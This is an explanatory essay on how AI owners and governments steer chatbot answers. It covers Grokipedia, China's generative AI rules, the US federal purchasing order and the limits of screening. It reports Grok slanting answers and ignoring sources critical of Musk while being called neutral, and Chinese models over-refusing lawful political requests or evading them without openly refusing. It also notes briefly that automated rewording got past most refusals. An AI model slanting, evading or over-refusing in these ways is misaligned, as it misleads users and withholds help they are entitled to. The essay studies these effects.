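Grokipedia extends xAI's influence to people who never use Grok. The company launched this encyclopedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles written by Grok. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia's articles borrowed heavily from Wikipedia but were longer and had many more citations. Grokipedia had largely dropped Wikipedia's restrictions on sources, and some articles cited conversations with Grok. Fact-checkers at PolitiFact found that where an article departed from Wikipedia, the new text often lacked a supporting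 source or added misleading or opinionated claims.

Earlier research summarised in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) found that both encyclopedias mostly framed subjects in left-leaning ways, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) examined biographies of American politicians to find the cause of such differences. They used a program to estimate the probability that each sentence's author supported conservatives, and the probability that the author supported liberals. They calculated an article's lean by subtracting its average liberal probability from its average conservative probability.

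In February 2026, 89% of Republicans had a biography that leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of Democrats. This looks like favouritism towards one party. But in November, for the 1,022 politicians whose votes in Congress gave them an ideology score, the shift depended on how liberal or conservative they were:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

The score runs from roughly −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. A conservative at 0.5 shifts right by 0.18, and a liberal at −0.5 shifts left by about 0.05. Koch and Posztos therefore describe Grokipedia as stretching the political spectrum instead of favouring a party. The stretch is lopsided, though, because a politician at 0 moves right by 0.067.

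They also tested whether Grokipedia helped candidates whom Musk supported. Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The classifier can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions, so part of the stretch may come from longer accounts of each politician's beliefs.

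Readers can suggest corrections to Grokipedia, but Grok decides whether to accept them. By February 2026 Grok was also making most of the suggestions, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). For *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 34,519 pages in the summer and found no suggestion accepted or rejected since late April. About 13,000 were waiting, including requests to mention that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had sold shares to the public in June. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, the site's log had also relabelled many accepted edits as rejected, although their text seemed to have stayed in the articles.

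Other companies' chatbots also cite Grokipedia. In March 2026, the search-data firm Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of it in AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, according to DiResta and Robertson. Wikipedia had about 25 million, 70 times as many. The count doesn't show how many answers relied on Grokipedia for a false or slanted claim. But someone who chose ChatGPT to avoid Musk's influence could still get an answer based on an article that his company's model wrote.

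### China's rules and what Chinese models refuse

xAI's instructions apply to its own products, whereas China's rules apply to every company that offers generative AI to the public there. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require developers to train on data from lawful sources and to try to make that data more accurate and objective. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. Those that could sway public opinion also need a government security assessment.

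A technical standard from early 2024 set numerical thresholds for these duties. Before taking text from a source, a developer had to inspect a sample, and could not use the source if more than 5% of the sample was illegal or harmful. Calls to subvert the state and harmful false information both counted. The finished model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions and answer at least 95% of another set, which covered subjects such as China's political system and history. The model therefore needed acceptable answers to political questions and couldn't refuse them all. A national standard with similar requirements followed in November 2025.

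*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models treat political requests by asking for help with lawful, nonviolent activities and changing only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

| Models | Cities in China | Cities in a foreign democracy | Invented cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
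| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the request named Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors were more concerned with posts that could bring people together than with criticism of the government. The Chinese models followed a similar pattern, refusing 32.6% of requests to express an opinion and 59.7% of requests to organise other people. The gap remained when the activity supported the government, with refusal rates of 23.6% for opinions and 53.7% for organising.

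But the models went further than the censors described in that research, and refused 42% of requests that only criticised the government. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four recognised mere criticism 95% of the time, so confusion doesn't explain the refusals. The fourth refused to classify some of the requests. Companies may block more than they need to because the penalty for blocking too little is worse. Ordinary safety training may also have made the models more likely to refuse anything that looks sensitive.

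The models avoided requests in different ways depending on the language. In Chinese, the gap between refusal rates for Chinese and foreign cities shrank from 62 points to about 20, but 23% of responses to political requests were evasive, compared with 2% in English. The evasive responses gave heavily qualified help or sent the user to official channels without openly refusing. An audit that counted only refusals would make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they were.

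Many of the refusals were also easy to get around. In a separate test with preliminary results, a program that kept rewording refused English requests got the Chinese models to help in 74.5% of cases. Most people would probably give up after the first refusal, so even a weak restriction can keep information from them.

The experiment doesn't show that Chinese law caused the refusals. American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, although the effect was much smaller. In another test, Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful ones of similar severity. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points wider for political requests, but that difference could have been due to chance, and it disappeared when they left out two American models.

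A filter on a company's servers affects only people who use that company's service, while a refusal learned in training is copied along with the model's weights. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the two small open models also refused more often for China than for other countries, 36.8% against 22.2%, but one of them came from Meta. The researchers could not separate the two kinds of restriction in the other models.

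### A condition of sale in the United States

The American government has used its position as a customer to steer models. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which applies to language models federal agencies buy. The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate what models do in the private market.

The order sets out two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

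In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write both principles into contracts and update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Agencies were to ask sellers for at least an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model and a way for users to report bad answers. A company that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for shutting its system down.

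This gives the US government much less control than China's government has, since a company can decline to sell to it and keep serving everyone else. This could still affect the public, because developers usually build one model for many customers and might not want to maintain a separate one for the government.

The order also has to rely on somebody's judgment of what is true and neutral. Its example of a dogma is DEI, and it gives none that conservatives might hold. A company that wants a contract may therefore tune its model to avoid what it thinks officials dislike, even if nobody tells it to. The disclosure provision is easier to defend because it lets a company meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, which other people can then judge.

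### The same screen for lies and truths

xAI, Beijing and Washington all say that they want accurate answers. There is an old worry about censorship that applies to each of them:

1. Text alone often doesn't reveal whether a claim is true, so a screen has to stop a page because of something else, such as its address, its wording or its subject.
2. A screen that works this way will stop true pages as readily as false ones.
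3. So anyone who can keep lies out of a model with such a screen can also keep truths out.

To stop the town hall's campaign, a chatbot company would put forty addresses on a blocklist. If the town hall bought the company, it could replace those addresses with that of the historian who had posted the 1932 newspaper, and the software would work the same way. Grok's instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk of spreading misinformation had the same form as an instruction to ignore the Pravda network.

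The argument holds for blocklists, word filters and instructions to distrust a publisher, but not for every protection. A program that checks mathematical proofs will accept a valid proof no matter who owns the program, unless the owner tampers with the checker. Labeling a site as government-controlled leaves it available to read, so a wrong label does less damage than a wrong block. Adding a good source to a subject that few pages cover is also safer than removing a bad one, though a liar can add sources too.

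Blocking propaganda takes the same tools as blocking the news, so what the tools do depends on who controls them and what stops that person from misusing them. This alone does not make blocking propaganda as bad as blocking the news. Abandoning screening altogether would only favour whoever publishes the most.

It matters who decides, partly because some decisions reach further than others. When xAI changed Grok's prompt, users could ask another chatbot, but someone in China who moves from one public AI service to another is still subject to the same rules. The decider's interests also matter. The town hall may judge everything well except the age of its own bridge, and a government is poorly placed to decide which claims about itself are false.

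Publishing the rule helps only to a limited extent. The New York Times could measure the effect of Grok's prompts because it had their text, but the text didn't explain why Grok searched for Musk's opinions. China also publishes its measures, but a published rule restrains the people who wrote it only if others can criticise it and have some way to get it changed.

Comparing systems can reveal undisclosed restrictions. Anyone with a Chinese and an American chatbot could repeat a small part of Liu and colleagues' experiment by swapping the name of a city. But comparison can't reveal a slant that every system shares. For example, someone who asked several chatbots about China's leaders in Chinese would probably find that they agreed, since all the models Waight and colleagues tested gave more favorable answers in that language.

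### Owners, public rules and competition

Perhaps owners should be free to steer their models as they like. Newspaper owners choose their editorial line, and few people think a government should choose it for them. Owners can also react faster than legislatures. xAI quickly disabled the May 2025 prompt, while a law against it would have taken months or years. Somebody also has to choose a model's sources and instructions, so taking that choice from the owner only gives it to someone else.

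The comparison with newspapers is imperfect because readers usually know a newspaper's politics and all see the same page. A chatbot answers each user in private, and its owner can change its instructions overnight without telling anyone. xAI described Grok as politically neutral while its prompts were moving the answers to the right. Owner discretion would be easier to accept if owners had to disclose when they used it.

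Public rules could require this, hold every company to the same standard and give users grounds for complaint. But the government writing the rules has interests of its own, and companies can't be sure what words such as "neutral" or "harmful" cover. Companies that fear a penalty will probably block too much, as the Chinese models may have done with simple criticism. Requiring companies to publish their instructions, record every change and list the sites they block seems safer than making rules about which answers are true, though it would not cover what the model had learned in training.

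Competition between models can limit bias without an official definition of truth. Users who dislike Grok's answers can switch to another model, and researchers can test rival systems against one another. This works only if people notice the slant and mind it. Many will use whichever chatbot came with their phone, and some will prefer one that agrees with them, in which case competition rewards bias. The rivals also aren't fully independent, since they train on much of the same web and some cite Grokipedia.

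Competition also depends on governments letting rival models in and on new companies being able to afford to build them. Open models help with the cost, because anyone with suitable hardware can run one without the developer's standing instructions or server filters, and can fine-tune it further. But new users still start with any slant in the weights.
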